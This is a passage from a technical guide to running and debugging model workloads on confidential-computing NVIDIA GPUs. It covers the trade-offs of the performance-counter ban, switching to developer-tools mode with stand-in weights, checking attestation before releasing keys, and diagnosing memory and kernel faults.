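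The lack of production support for cuda-gdb is harder to explain, because the debugger runs inside the VM, where its user may already have access to everything it would show. One clue is that Nertney described developer-tools mode as full protection except for "the data paths required to run the developer tools". In production mode, a GPU engine can write outside the protected region only if hardware encrypts what it writes, so a tool that relies on an engine without that encryption cannot send its data to the CPU. If this is the obstacle, the restriction on cuda-gdb is partly an engineering gap that NVIDIA could close without weakening the protection. The same obstacle would also explain why CUPTI's tracing functions are unsupported in production mode, even though they don't need performance counters.

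Timing is also a side channel. In the four-bit example, each multiplication takes time, so a precise enough timer would reveal the key just as the instruction counter did. Naghibijouybari and colleagues list timing as a third source of leakage, along with counters and memory queries. NVIDIA restricts the GPU's hardware event system to administrators under the same rule as the counters, which suggests that it considers precise records of events sensitive too.

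The negative durations that CUDA events can return are probably a side effect of how confidential mode handles timestamps, not a security measure. A deliberate defence would more likely return an error or a rounded time.

NVIDIA's white papers describe a ban on performance counters but do not mention `%globaltimer`, a clock that a kernel can read from inside the GPU. It appears to remain readable in production mode, so it is useful for measurement and the ban is less complete than it first seems.

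### The case for banning every counter

Because the hardware enforces the shutoff, a remote party has very little to check. No driver setting, root account or hypervisor can turn the counters back on while the GPU stays in production mode, and the attestation report shows the mode. If software enforced the shutoff instead, the model owner would have to trust whoever configured the driver, or inspect the configuration and make sure nobody changed it later.

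The ban also guards against attacks nobody has thought of yet. AMD had thought such monitoring harmless to data before the work of Gast and colleagues, who needed only six of the 228 events they found exposed. The counter in *Telescope* also included speculative work, which a processor does in advance and may throw away. This helped the attackers leak a protected VM's memory at 52.6 bits per second. To allow only "safe" GPU counters, NVIDIA would have to rule out unexpected leaks like these for every counter on every new chip.

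On CPUs, a ban on counters largely hurts the host. TU Graz, where most of the CounterSEVeillance team works, points out that cloud providers use CPU counters to monitor their systems and that counters often help detect malicious software. When the host has handed a GPU over to one VM, the ban mainly affects the tenant, who can't profile a slow kernel.

Making the counters less precise is an alternative to disabling them. *TEEcorrelate* (2025) proposes this for CPUs: the host would see values within 1,024 of the true count. Attacks that had taken between 0.58 and 429 seconds would then take between 1 and 775.6 days, with an estimated slowdown of less than 0.09%. Naghibijouybari and colleagues tried a similar defence on GPU memory queries. When they rounded the results to 4 MB and limited how often a program could query memory, the spy's precision on 50 websites fell to about 4%, close to the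 2% expected from guessing. They expected the same approach to work for counters but did not test it.

For profiling, an error of 1,024 hardly matters. The count for a kernel that executes a billion instructions would be off by about one part in a million. Blurring therefore hides single steps, such as one bit of a key, but not the large totals that reveal the size of a neural network's layers.

### The case that the ban is too broad

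Both 2018 counter experiments needed a spy and a victim on the same GPU. Dividing a GPU into sections does not reliably isolate the two. *Veiled Pathways* reports side channels that bypass MIG, NVIDIA's hardware partitioning for server GPUs, and work without root access. Passthrough avoids this problem because tenants never share a GPU.

That leaves the host and the VM itself as possible readers of the counters. The GPU's firewall and the limits on the management controller already block the host, so NVIDIA could in principle let the VM read the counters and keep hiding them from the host. If one organisation owns the VM, the weights and the prompts, it can already read all of them, and it would learn nothing from a count of cache misses that it isn't entitled to know. For this owner, the ban has little security value and makes slow kernels much harder to diagnose.

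NVIDIA may have chosen a uniform ban because it expected tenants to share GPUs. In 2023 Nertney listed three ways to give a VM protected GPUs, one of which was to assign it part of a GPU. The 2018 attack would have been a direct threat if several tenants shared a chip. Passthrough rules out such sharing, so this reason is now much weaker.

The clock is a weaker argument against the ban. Even if a kernel can still read `%globaltimer`, disabling the counters hides information, because a clock gives a single number for cache misses, arithmetic and waiting combined, whereas counters report them separately. The host can't use this clock either, since it can't run a kernel on the GPU. The host can still time the unencrypted queue data that Gu and colleagues found, but disabling the GPU's counters doesn't affect that leak.

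The case against the ban is strong when the VM has one owner and the host is the only adversary. Testing of a proprietary model by an outside researcher is different, because the researcher shares the VM with the model owner and must not learn the weights.

Counters could reveal a lot about the model's shape. Suppose one layer multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 16,384 grid of weights, with two bytes per weight. The GPU reads about 134 million bytes of weights and writes 16,384 results, or 32,768 bytes. A researcher who sees both counts can divide the bytes written by two to get the layer's output width, then use the bytes read to work out the input width. Real kernels read some data twice and add padding, so the calculation would be less exact. But a researcher could repeat it for every layer and add up the model's total size, which developers treat as highly sensitive, according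 to McCann-Sayles and Verma.

The values of the weights are much safer because the counts barely depend on them. An ordinary matrix multiplication executes the same instructions whether a weight is 0.1 or 0.9. Prompts can affect the counts more, especially in a mixture-of-experts model, where the input determines which parts of the network run. The researcher would usually know the prompts already, and could choose them to expose differences between parts of the model.

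Restricting the researcher to counters for their own kernels would not fully solve this. If those kernels ran at the same time as the model's, the researcher would be in the same position as the 2018 spy, but inside a single VM with no other customer on the GPU. `%globaltimer` would let such a spy make a cruder version of the same measurement. In the design by Trask and colleagues, both parties must approve code before it runs, so the model owner could refuse a kernel that seems to do nothing except exercise the cache.

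The ban's protection also depends on what the researcher is already allowed to see. A researcher allowed to copy out activations learns the width of each layer from them, because an activation vector has one number for each neuron. That researcher would gain less from counters than one who sees only the model's answers.

Two parties could agree on a compromise, such as letting only the model owner's approved profiler read the counters and having both sides check its report before it leaves the VM. Production mode has no setting for this. The GPU cannot detect whether a VM has one owner or two parties who distrust each other, so it applies the restrictions that are safe for distrusting parties to every VM.

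## Reproducing faults in developer-tools mode, and what that mode gives up

Developer-tools mode lets a researcher trace a program, and probably debug it, while the program still uses the confidential path to the GPU. The mode is safe only for material that the host operator is allowed to see, so the researcher replaces the secret weights with public or random weights of the same shape and looks for the fault with those. Once the program is fixed, the researcher returns it to production mode with the real weights.

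### Switching the mode and switching back

1. Shut down the VM. The host must leave the GPU alone while a VM is using it. In *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user kept querying the GPU's mode from the host while the VM was running. The host tool reported a broken GPU, and the VM found no GPU at all. One reply suggested that the host's queries had locked the GPU, but the user had also installed an unsupported driver, so the cause is uncertain.

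2. Have the host operator set the mode and reset the GPU. NVIDIA provides a script for this, `nvidia_gpu_tools.py`, which the operator runs as root and points at the GPU's PCIe address. The option `--set-cc-mode` takes the value `devtools`, and a second option, `--reset-after-cc-mode-switch`, resets the GPU in the same run.

According to Nertney, a lock blocks access to the GPU's memory during the reset until the firmware has wiped it, so the host operator cannot read the last job's data by switching modes.

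3. Start the VM again from the host. A reboot from inside may not be enough: on the AMD set-up that NVIDIA documented in 2024, the reboot command simply ended the VM.

4. Inside the VM, confirm the mode with `nvidia-smi conf-compute -q`, load the stand-ins and reproduce the fault.

5. After fixing the fault, rebuild the VM image without the debugging tools. Shut down the VM, have the host operator repeat step 2 with `on` in place of `devtools`, and start the new image.

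6. Attest the machine, then run the failing case again in production mode, still with stand-ins. Release the real weights only if both succeed.

The test VM should have its own passwords, access tokens and disk keys, and should never mount a production disk. Otherwise a debugging session with harmless weights could still expose the credentials that protect the production weights.

The mode that a copied command sets is also worth checking, because NVIDIA's February 2024 deployment guide uses `devtools` in its main example. Pasting that command into a production set-up script would turn the protections off. The user who started the thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?* had seen a similar example and wondered whether full protection was possible at all.

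Tenants often cannot carry out steps 2 and 3, because both require control of the host and a cloud tenant usually gets access only once the VM is running. Google Cloud, for example, has tenants check the GPU's confidential status from inside the VM, and Alibaba Cloud's set-up steps for confidential instances begin with logging in to a running machine. A provider willing to switch modes would still have to interrupt the job, because the GPU must be reset.

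### What the host operator may gain

NVIDIA has described the loss of protection in developer-tools mode inconsistently. In its introduction to the H100's modes, NVIDIA says that developer-tools mode disables the security protections. In the July 2023 white paper, Nertney says that the encryption paths and bounce buffers all stay on and that the mode only unblocks the performance counters.

In developer-tools mode, the driver could still encrypt every transfer while the firewall around GPU memory was open, and the host operator could then read the weights straight from the GPU. Encryption would still be useful for debugging, because the program would take the same route as in production, but it would not keep anything secret.

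No published test settles the question. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's registers from the host in production mode and in CC-Off mode, but not in developer-tools mode. Repeating the scan in that mode would show how many registers become readable. Trying to read the protected region of GPU memory from the host would be a more important test.

A GPU in developer-tools mode fails attestation, so a remote party could not verify its protections even if most of them still worked. The safe assumption when deciding what to load is that the host operator can read everything sent to the GPU, including weights, prompts, activations and kernels. The CPU encrypts the VM's own memory separately, and the GPU's mode does not switch that encryption off.

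### The GPU-Ready bit

In production mode, the driver accepts no work until the GPU-Ready bit is set. NVIDIA added this bit to prevent anyone from using the GPU by accident before attesting it. NVIDIA's attestation software can set the bit after a successful check, or a user can set it with `nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`.

In developer-tools mode, the bit is already set when the GPU starts. NVIDIA lists this as a known issue in the R580 release notes and advises users to attest the GPU before doing any work. This is convenient for debugging, but it removes a safeguard that a production script may depend on.

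Suppose whoever wrote a start-up script forgot to include attestation, so the script loads the driver, loads the weights and begins answering requests. In production mode the first CUDA call fails, which makes the mistake obvious. But if the host operator has put the GPU in developer-tools mode, the script runs normally and the model gives correct answers, even though attestation would have failed if the script had run it.

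Even in production mode, the bit is weak evidence that the GPU was attested. Under Google Cloud's instructions, the tenant sets it by hand after each reboot, and a script can set it without attesting anything. Clearing the bit is also a poor way to stop a suspicious GPU, because NVIDIA warns that if it is set to 0 after attestation, the driver fails to load until the whole VM is reset.

The command `nvidia-smi conf-compute -f` may print "CC status: ON" even when the GPU is in developer-tools mode, since NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* list that mode separately from the setting that shows whether the confidential computing feature is enabled. Google Cloud and a reply in the forum thread on the broken GPU both recommend this command as a check. The longer `-q` report is a better check for someone who can run commands on the machine, but a remote model owner needs a signed report.

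### Checking the mode before releasing weights

If the host operator copies the weights while the GPU is in the wrong mode, even for a few minutes, turning the protections on afterwards does not help. The model owner should therefore send the weights encrypted and keep the key on a separate server, which releases it only after checking the attestation result.

The server should require a new attestation each time the VM starts, because a host operator can stop the VM, change the GPU's mode and start it again. The VM should also keep the key only in memory. If it saved the key to its disk, it could decrypt and load the weights after such a restart without contacting the server.

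NVIDIA's verifier returns its findings as a signed list of claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines 31 detailed claims in its current version, along with an overall result. These are the most useful for deciding whether to release weights:

| Claim | Value to require | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | `true` | A failure in the verifier's overall check |
| `measres` | `success` | Firmware or settings that differ from NVIDIA's reference values |
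| `dbgstat` | `disabled` | Active debugging facilities on the GPU |
| `secboot` | `true` | A GPU with secure boot turned off |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | `true` | A forged report |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | `true` | An old report sent again |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` and `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | On the owner's approved list | Versions with known flaws |

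The nonce is a random number that the verifier sends with its request. A report saved from an earlier session in production mode would contain a different number, so the host operator could not use that report to hide a later switch to developer-tools mode.

NVIDIA states that attestation fails in developer-tools mode but does not say which claim changes. `dbgstat` seems the most likely, but its definition mentions only "GPU debug facilities", which may or may not include this mode, so a policy that checks only `dbgstat` might not detect it.

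The best way to check whether the policy is strict enough is to test it on a GPU deliberately put in developer-tools mode, with a worthless key on the server. If the server releases the key, the policy is too weak. The claims from this test also show what changed on that firmware version.

This test would probably catch a mistake that is easy to copy from the 2024 deployment guide. The guide's sample program applies a policy with only two conditions, which NVIDIA says is met as long as the program detects a GPU and obtains its measurements. NVIDIA also provides a fuller example with 28 conditions. A GPU in developer-tools mode could plausibly meet the two conditions while failing the comparison of its measurements. The sample also prints the attestation result, but a script that used only the policy result would miss that failure.

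Claim names and values also change between versions. In the first version of the remote verifier's claims, `measres` was `comparison-successful` rather than `success`, so a policy should specify the version it expects and reject any other. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the claims as identical to Hopper's, so a single-GPU policy written for Hopper should also work on Blackwell. For Protected PCIe, NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* adds checks that every GPU is in that mode and that the switches connecting them are properly configured.

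### The CPU's own debug settings

Intel and AMD both let the host start a protected VM in a debuggable state, whatever mode the GPU is in. The host operator can then read the weights from the VM even if the GPU passes all of these checks.

| CPU setting | What the host can read when it is on | Where a verifier can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX debug attribute | The VM's private memory and CPU state, such as registers | `tdx_td_attributes_debug` in the claims |
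| AMD SEV-SNP debug policy | The VM's memory, which AMD's security processor decrypts page by page on request, including saved registers | The debug bit in the report's guest policy |

The host chooses both settings when it launches the VM and cannot change them while the VM runs. A key server should require both to be off.

If the CPU setting is on, the GPU's protections are of little use. The weights pass through the VM's memory before they reach the GPU, so the host operator can copy them there. The same memory holds the driver's session keys, which would let the operator decrypt the traffic in the bounce buffer. Intel therefore describes attesting the GPU alone as an incomplete solution and prefers to check the CPU and GPU together.

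Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a common format for such combined results. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) propose that a model owner release secrets only if the CPU, the VM and every GPU pass. For VMs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, their format also records whether debugging was enabled for the boot process, the OS kernel or the hypervisor.

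A model owner should check the individual claims as well as the overall result, because an overall pass can hide important details. In the draft's illustrative example, the Intel part has the status "affirming" even though its firmware is marked "OutOfDate" and two security advisories apply to it.

Some settings help with debugging without exposing memory to the host. One of them lets the VM use the CPU's performance counters, and the `tdx_td_attributes_perfmon` claim shows whether it is on. A researcher may need this setting to profile CPU code in production, so whoever writes the policy should reject it only as a deliberate choice.

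Debugging most GPU faults does not require the CPU's debug setting, because a debugger inside the VM can read the program's CPU memory. Debugging from the host is mainly useful when the VM crashes too early to write a log, and it should be limited to a VM that contains no secrets.

### Making stand-in weights

Stand-in weights should match the real ones in shape, number format and file layout, so that the program runs the same kernels and allocates the same amount of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 GB for its weights whether the values are trained or random. Many crashes and memory errors depend only on these sizes, so they will also appear with random weights.

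A public model with the same architecture, if one exists, is a better choice than random weights because its activations are realistic and its answers are readable enough to show when something has gone wrong. Random weights can match any shape, but their output is nonsense. When using them, it helps to fix the random seed so that a fault can be repeated, and to give the values roughly the same spread as trained weights.

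Stand-in weights hide the real values but not the model's shape, and the host operator may also be able to read the kernels. This can be a problem for a proprietary model, whose size may be secret. The model owner could instead run the test on its own hardware or use a smaller model with the same types of layer, although some faults may appear only at full size.

Some faults depend on the values themselves, or on how a trained model behaves:

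- *Numerical overflow.* The largest number in half precision, a common 16-bit format, is 65,504. If a layer adds up 4,096 products of inputs around 1 and random weights around 0.02, the typical result is only about 1.3. Trained models sometimes produce much larger activations. Multiplying two values of 300 gives 90,000, which overflows to infinity and can ruin every later result. Scaling up some of the stand-in weights can imitate this.

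- *Expert routing.* Suppose a mixture-of-experts model sends each of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) to two of its 64 experts. An even split gives each expert 256. A trained model might send 1,000 tokens from a prompt full of computer code to the same expert and overflow a buffer with room for 512. Random weights are unlikely to reproduce that pattern, but a test can force every token to one expert.

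- *Data-dependent lengths.* A trained model ends its answer by producing a stop token. A random model that chooses almost evenly among 128,000 tokens has only about a 3% chance of stopping within 4,000 steps, so nearly every answer runs to the length limit. This tests memory use well, but it misses faults that occur when short and long answers finish at different times. If both parties agree to release the lengths of real answers, a test can replay them.

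- *Faults in the weight files.* One damaged file or wrong scaling factor can break the real model, and newly generated stand-ins will not contain it. Checksums calculated inside the production VM are a better test.

- *Faults triggered by particular answers.* A program may crash when the model calls an outside tool or returns badly formed data. Random text rarely reaches that code, so the test needs prepared answers.

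Prompts also need stand-ins. A public text with the same number of tokens will usually reproduce a fault that depends on length, but not one caused by an unusual character or a particular subject.

### Choosing a test environment

The best environment depends on whether the fault needs the real weights and whether it needs confidential computing.

| Test environment | When to use it | What the host operator may see | What it can miss |
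|---|---|---|---|
| Production mode | The fault needs real weights or prompts, or involves attestation or key release | Traffic patterns, and any output that someone exports unencrypted | The cause, because few GPU tools work |
| Developer-tools mode with stand-ins | The fault appears with stand-ins, but only with confidential computing on | Assume everything sent to the GPU, including the model's shape | Faults that depend on real values, and some that depend on production protections |
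| CC-Off with stand-ins | The fault also appears without confidential computing, or the researcher needs a full kernel profiler | Everything | Faults that depend on real values or on confidential computing |

A good first test is to run the stand-ins in production mode, which requires no help from the host operator if the parties already allow test weights there. If the fault disappears, it probably depends on the real weights or prompts, and the investigation has to stay in production. If the fault remains, the next test is to run them in CC-Off mode, where more tools work. A fault that also appears there is an ordinary bug that can be debugged without a confidential machine.

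A fault that disappears in CC-Off probably comes from confidential computing itself, so developer-tools mode is the place to investigate it. The cause may be an unsupported call. For example, `cudaHostRegister`, which prepares existing CPU memory for direct GPU access, works on an ordinary machine but returns a "not supported" error in confidential mode. NVIDIA also warns that the GPU's limited number of secure copy channels restricts how many CUDA contexts can exist at once. A server that starts a separate process for each user could reach that limit only when confidential computing is on.

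Developer-tools mode can also hide faults. It will not reveal a missing attestation step, because the GPU-Ready bit is already set. Memory errors might behave differently. Gu and colleagues explain that in confidential mode, a kernel that accesses memory outside the GPU's protected region triggers a fault. If developer-tools mode relaxes that rule, a bad pointer could read the wrong data without any error and then crash the program in production. Added tools also change a program's timing, which can hide a fault that depends on the order of two events.

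## Diagnosing out-of-memory errors

A researcher can diagnose most out-of-memory errors in production mode, because the figures come from the driver, the OS kernel and the program's own records, not from performance counters. But several shortages look alike. A protected job can run out of GPU memory, ordinary memory in the VM, shared buffer space between the two, or the secure channels that carry encrypted copies.

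| What ran out | Typical message | First check |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | `CUDA out of memory` from PyTorch, or `cudaErrorMemoryAllocation` from CUDA | Free GPU memory in `nvidia-smi -q -d MEMORY` |
| Unbroken space in PyTorch's allocator (fragmentation) | `CUDA out of memory`, with a large amount "reserved by PyTorch but unallocated" | Whether that amount exceeds the failed request |
| VM memory | Often only `Killed`; the OS kernel log has `Out of memory: Killed process` | `dmesg`, then `free -h` |
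| Bounce-buffer space | `swiotlb buffer is full` in the OS kernel log | Which device the line names, and how many slots were in use |
| CUDA contexts or secure copy channels | None that NVIDIA documents; a new process probably fails at its first CUDA call | Whether it starts after another GPU process stops |

### Full or fragmented GPU memory

PyTorch's allocator takes large blocks of GPU memory from the driver and divides them among tensors. When the program deletes a tensor, the allocator keeps the memory for reuse, so it usually holds more memory than the tensors occupy.

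Suppose the allocator holds 160 GB, tensors occupy 154 GB, and a request for 1 GB fails. If the unused 6 GB consists of twelve separate gaps of 0.5 GB, none is large enough, and the problem is fragmentation. If the tensors instead occupied 159.8 GB, the GPU would be full.

Calling `torch.cuda.empty_cache()` after an out-of-memory error rarely helps, because PyTorch has already returned its completely unused blocks to the driver and retried the allocation. Repeated calls are also slow in confidential mode. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog) reports that on an H100 in developer-tools mode, `cudaMalloc` took 5.67 times as long as with confidential computing off, and `cudaFree` took 10.54 times as long.

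PyTorch's `expandable_segments:True` setting is a better remedy, since it lets the allocator extend an existing block. It relies on CUDA's virtual memory functions. The only restriction NVIDIA lists for these functions applies to some imported memory in Protected PCIe, so the setting should work on a single protected GPU.

A nearly full GPU is normal under vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. vLLM reserves a fixed share of GPU memory when it starts and uses the space left after loading the model's weights for cache. If no space is left, it stops with the error `No available memory for the cache blocks`. If the cache fills up later, vLLM postpones some requests, so the shortage appears as a delay.

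### Measurements that need no counters

| Method | What it shows | Production mode |
|---|---|---|
| `nvidia-smi` or a driver query | Total, used and free GPU memory | Works (observed) |
| PyTorch allocator statistics | Memory held by the allocator and memory occupied by tensors | Should work, because PyTorch keeps these records on the CPU |
| PyTorch memory snapshot | The size of each allocation and the code that requested it | Should work for the same reason, but no published test confirms it |
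| Arithmetic budget | How much memory the job ought to need | Needs no tool |

Asad and Grunseid checked memory use on a B200 GPU with confidential computing on. After a model with 120 billion parameters had loaded, about 156 GB of the 183 GB of usable memory was in use.

The sample output in Red Hat's *What is the significance of "FB memory usage" and "BAR1 memory usage"* has a separate entry for protected memory. A total of zero there can mean that the GPU lacks confidential computing, as with the 960 in the forum thread *Confidential Compute memory attributes are reported as zero on unsupported GPU*. It does not mean that the memory is full. Programs can also request these figures through two functions listed in NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, one for the sizes of protected and unprotected memory and another for how much protected memory is in use.

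In PyTorch, `torch.cuda.mem_get_info()` returns the GPU's free and total memory as reported by the driver, and `torch.cuda.memory_reserved()` returns the memory held by PyTorch's allocator. Subtracting the free and reserved memory from the total gives the memory used outside the allocator. If the driver reports 170 GB in use and the allocator holds 160 GB, CUDA itself, communication buffers or other processes are using the other 10 GB.

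A memory snapshot helps when memory totals are not enough to diagnose the failure. The program calls `torch.cuda.memory._record_memory_history()` before it loads the model, catches the out-of-memory error, and calls `torch.cuda.memory._dump_snapshot("memory.pickle")`. PyTorch's viewer displays the file as a timeline. A steady rise suggests that the program is keeping tensors it no longer needs, and a sudden peak suggests one large request. Both function names start with an underscore because PyTorch may change them between versions. The file contains no tensor values, but the allocation sizes it records can reveal the model's shape, so the model owner may not let it leave the VM.

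Snapshots should work in production. *The Serialized Bridge* reports using the PyTorch profiler to time individual copy operations with confidential computing on, and recording allocations requires less from the GPU than that.

### A worked memory budget

For a language model, the largest items are usually the weights and the key-value cache. The cache holds two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, so that the model does not have to recompute them. The bytes it needs per token are:

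2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and two-byte values needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. Suppose its weights take 140 GB and the serving program may use 90% of a B200's 183 GB:

| Item | GB |
|---|---|
| Memory the program may use | 164.7 |
| Weights | 140.0 |
| Left for cache, activations and workspace | 24.7 |

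If the cache took all the remaining space, it would hold about 75,000 tokens. That is enough for nine requests of 8,192 tokens each, but a single request of 131,072 tokens would need 43 GB and would not fit. Activations and workspace (temporary memory that kernels use) also need room. If they peak at 5 GB, the cache can hold about 60,000 tokens.

Research code can use far more memory than ordinary serving. If each layer of this model outputs 8,192 numbers per token, saving every layer's output takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes per token, four times as much as the cache. Keeping these activations on the GPU for 10,000 tokens would take 13.1 GB, so a model that serves requests without trouble may run out of memory when a researcher starts recording its activations.

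Confidential computing itself adds little memory use. Asad and Grunseid found that the driver reserves a fixed 700 MB on a B200 for allocations it moves into protected memory. In this example, that equals about 2,100 tokens of cache, or nearer 1,900 if the program takes 90% of whatever memory remains. The reserve does not grow with the job, so it matters only near the limit. For example, a configuration with 500 MB to spare in CC-Off would be 200 MB short in production. Other GPUs and drivers may reserve a different amount, and comparing free memory on an idle GPU in both modes would show how much.

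Confusing binary and decimal units can cause an error larger than the reserve. `nvidia-smi` reports memory in MiB (1,048,576 bytes each), so reading 183,000 MiB as 183 GB would understate the memory by 8.9 GB, enough for about 27,000 tokens. *The Serialized Bridge* lists 288 GB of memory for a B300 and 267 GiB observed, but 267 GiB is about 287 GB, so almost no memory is missing.

### VM memory

When the VM runs out of memory, Linux kills a process. The program can't log an error first, so the cause appears only in the kernel log. This can easily happen while weights are loading through the VM's private memory. A loader that reads all 140 GB before copying anything to the GPU needs at least that much VM memory, but one that works file by file needs far less. The weights of GPT-OSS-120B, for example, take 59 GiB in 15 files, or about 4 GiB per file. In a container, the memory limit may be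 lower than the VM's total.

The host can also run short of memory. NVIDIA advises that the host have twice as much memory as its VMs can be allocated, because of a problem in QEMU, the software that runs the VMs. Version 10.1 fixes the problem, but with an affected version, a 512 GB VM would need a host with 1 TB. A researcher cannot check the host from inside the VM, so if the VM fails to start or disappears, the host operator has to investigate.

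### Bounce buffers

SWIOTLB, Linux's own bounce buffer, handles disk and network traffic. According to Google Cloud, it defaults to 64 MB and takes its space from the VM's memory. Heavy disk reads, including those that load model weights, can fill it.

The boot option `swiotlb=` enlarges the buffer. Google's template describes the value as a size in bytes, but in Linux it is a number of 2 KB slots, so a 512 MB buffer needs `swiotlb=262144`. Changing a boot option may change the VM's attestation measurements, so the parties may need to approve the change first.

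The message `swiotlb buffer is full` can appear when the buffer is almost empty. In a log from *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100*, a request for 368,640 bytes failed with only 693 of 524,288 slots in use. It probably failed because Linux limits a single request to 128 adjacent slots, or 256 KB. A larger buffer would not raise that limit. The message also appears outside confidential computing. In *Nvidia 0000:1a:00.0*, a user with an older, ordinary server got it with 2,048 of 32,768 slots in use, followed by the driver error `Failed to create a DMA mapping!`.

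Both logs list the GPU as the device, but GPU copies bypassed SWIOTLB on the newer B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested. The driver on that system moved data through its own buffers about 517 KB at a time, so even a 10 GB copy did not need a large buffer. Enlarging SWIOTLB may help if the message lists a disk or network device, but if it lists the GPU, it is better to check the driver version.

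### Contexts and secure channels

Each program that uses the GPU normally creates a CUDA context, which counts towards the limit set by the secure copy channels. In February 2024, NVIDIA said that Hopper supports at most 18 contexts at once. Its 2025 operations guide gives no number and states that the maximum depends on the system and the GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* reports 24 contexts working at once on an RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, so 18 is not a general limit.

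With the older limit, a server that starts one process per user could fail at the nineteenth user even with plenty of GPU memory free. Confidential mode does not support NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, a common way to share a GPU among many processes. The alternative is to serve all users from one process.

On Blackwell with driver R580, sharing one context among video decoder sessions raises NVIDIA's stated limit from 28 sessions, each with its own context, to 190. NVIDIA attributes this limit to a software bug that it plans to fix, so newer drivers may allow more.

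A pause while contexts start is not necessarily a failure. In *The Serialized Bridge*, creating contexts for eight workers took 5.2 seconds and destroying them took 3.9 seconds.

### Pinned and managed memory

Confidential mode rules out direct GPU access to pinned memory, and the result depends on how the program obtained the memory. An NVIDIA employee explained the differences in the forum thread *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*:

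- If the program gets ordinary memory from `malloc` and copies it with a CUDA call, the CUDA library encrypts the data and sends it through a bounce buffer.
- If the program calls `cudaMallocHost` or `cudaHostAlloc`, the call succeeds but returns managed memory, which a separate part of the driver encrypts and moves.
- If the program gets memory from `malloc` and then tries to pin it with `cudaHostRegister`, the call fails.

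NVIDIA's 2024 notes describe pinned memory as unsupported, without distinguishing calls that fail from calls that behave differently. A "not supported" error during allocation therefore does not mean that memory has run out. The same restriction can break NVIDIA Performance Primitives, a library of image and signal processing functions, because parts of it rely on pinned memory.

The substitution can also lead a program to count a CPU buffer as GPU memory, because in Protected PCIe a query about a pointer from `cudaMallocHost` returns "device". Yang, Sonji and Jog found that pinned and ordinary memory transferred at nearly the same speed in confidential mode, so pinning brings little benefit. Turning it off is easy to try, for example with `pin_memory=False` in a PyTorch data loader.

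Managed memory can hide a shortage of GPU memory. If a program requests 20 GB with `cudaMalloc` when 10 GB is free, the call fails. The same request with `cudaMallocManaged` can succeed because the driver can keep part of the data in the VM's memory. When a kernel accesses a page (a small block of memory) that is not on the GPU, the driver moves another page out if the GPU is full, then encrypts the needed page and sends it to the GPU.

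Suppose a job needs 193 GB on a GPU with 183 GB and reads all of its data at every step. At least 10 GB has to enter the GPU at each step, and a similar amount has to leave. At the 11.26 GB per second that *The Serialized Bridge* measured for large transfers, moving 10 GB in takes about 0.9 seconds. Moving data page by page is usually much slower. In tests by Yang, Sonji and Jog, kernels using managed memory in confidential mode took on average 189 times as long as ordinary kernels outside it. The job keeps running but may be too slow to be useful. If the VM's memory also fills, Linux may kill the process.

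PyTorch tensors do not use managed memory by default, so exceeding GPU memory normally produces an error. Some libraries do use managed memory, for example in "paged" optimizers that save memory during training.

Deliberately moving cache or weights to the VM's memory also requires repeated encrypted transfers, and Asad and Grunseid advise against it for data the model uses often. If the model is accurate enough at lower precision, storing the cache in one-byte values would halve its size and raise the capacity in the worked example to about 150,000 tokens.

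### Order of checks

If nobody can log in to the VM, the program has to run these checks itself.

1. Save the full error message and the OS kernel log before anyone resets the machine.

2. Sort the failure by its message. `Killed` points to VM memory, `swiotlb buffer is full` to the device it names, and "not supported" to a forbidden call such as `cudaHostRegister`. For `CUDA out of memory`, continue with step 3. If a new process fails to start while GPU memory is free, stop another GPU process and try again. If it then starts, the number of contexts is the likely cause.

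3. Read the driver's total and free memory, and subtract the free memory and the allocator's share from the total. If the remainder is large, look for other processes on the GPU.

4. Compare the memory the allocator holds with the memory its tensors occupy. If the difference is larger than the failed request, try `expandable_segments:True`.

5. Compare the tensors' total with the budget. If the job was never going to fit, reduce the batch size, the request length or the number of saved activations. If it should have fitted, record a snapshot and look for allocations missing from the budget.

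6. If there is no error but the job slows sharply once GPU memory is full, halve the batch size. If the time per step falls by much more than half, managed memory is probably overflowing.

7. If the cause is still unclear, run stand-in weights of the same shape in production mode and in CC-Off. A job that fails only in production, and by less than about 700 MB on a B200, has probably run into the driver's reserve.

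## Diagnosing kernel failures and crashes

When a kernel crashes, the error message often points to the wrong line of code, and production mode has no supported GPU debugger. But a researcher can usually use error codes, the driver's log and a comparison between modes to work out which call failed and whether confidential computing caused the failure.

### Why errors appear late

After the CPU successfully submits a kernel, it moves on to the next line of the program without waiting for the GPU to finish. If the kernel then crashes, the error appears only at a later CUDA call, which may be in a different part of the code.

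*CUDA Core Dump*, a 2025 guide by Kaichao You from the vLLM project, shows that a kernel's error can be reported by a later, unrelated operation. Its example program runs two kernels and copies the result back to the CPU. The first kernel writes far outside its memory, but the error comes from the copy. In vLLM itself, a kernel crashed because it relied on a wrong assumption about the GLM-4.5V model, and the error message gave a line in unrelated code that combines results from several GPUs.

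After an illegal memory access, the driver marks the program's CUDA context as unusable and later GPU calls in that context also fail, so only the first error is informative. Restarting the program creates a new context and is worth trying before a GPU reset, which would erase evidence of the fault. A failed memory allocation is easier to diagnose because the call that returns the error is the one that failed, and the program can continue.

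### Steps for finding the failing call

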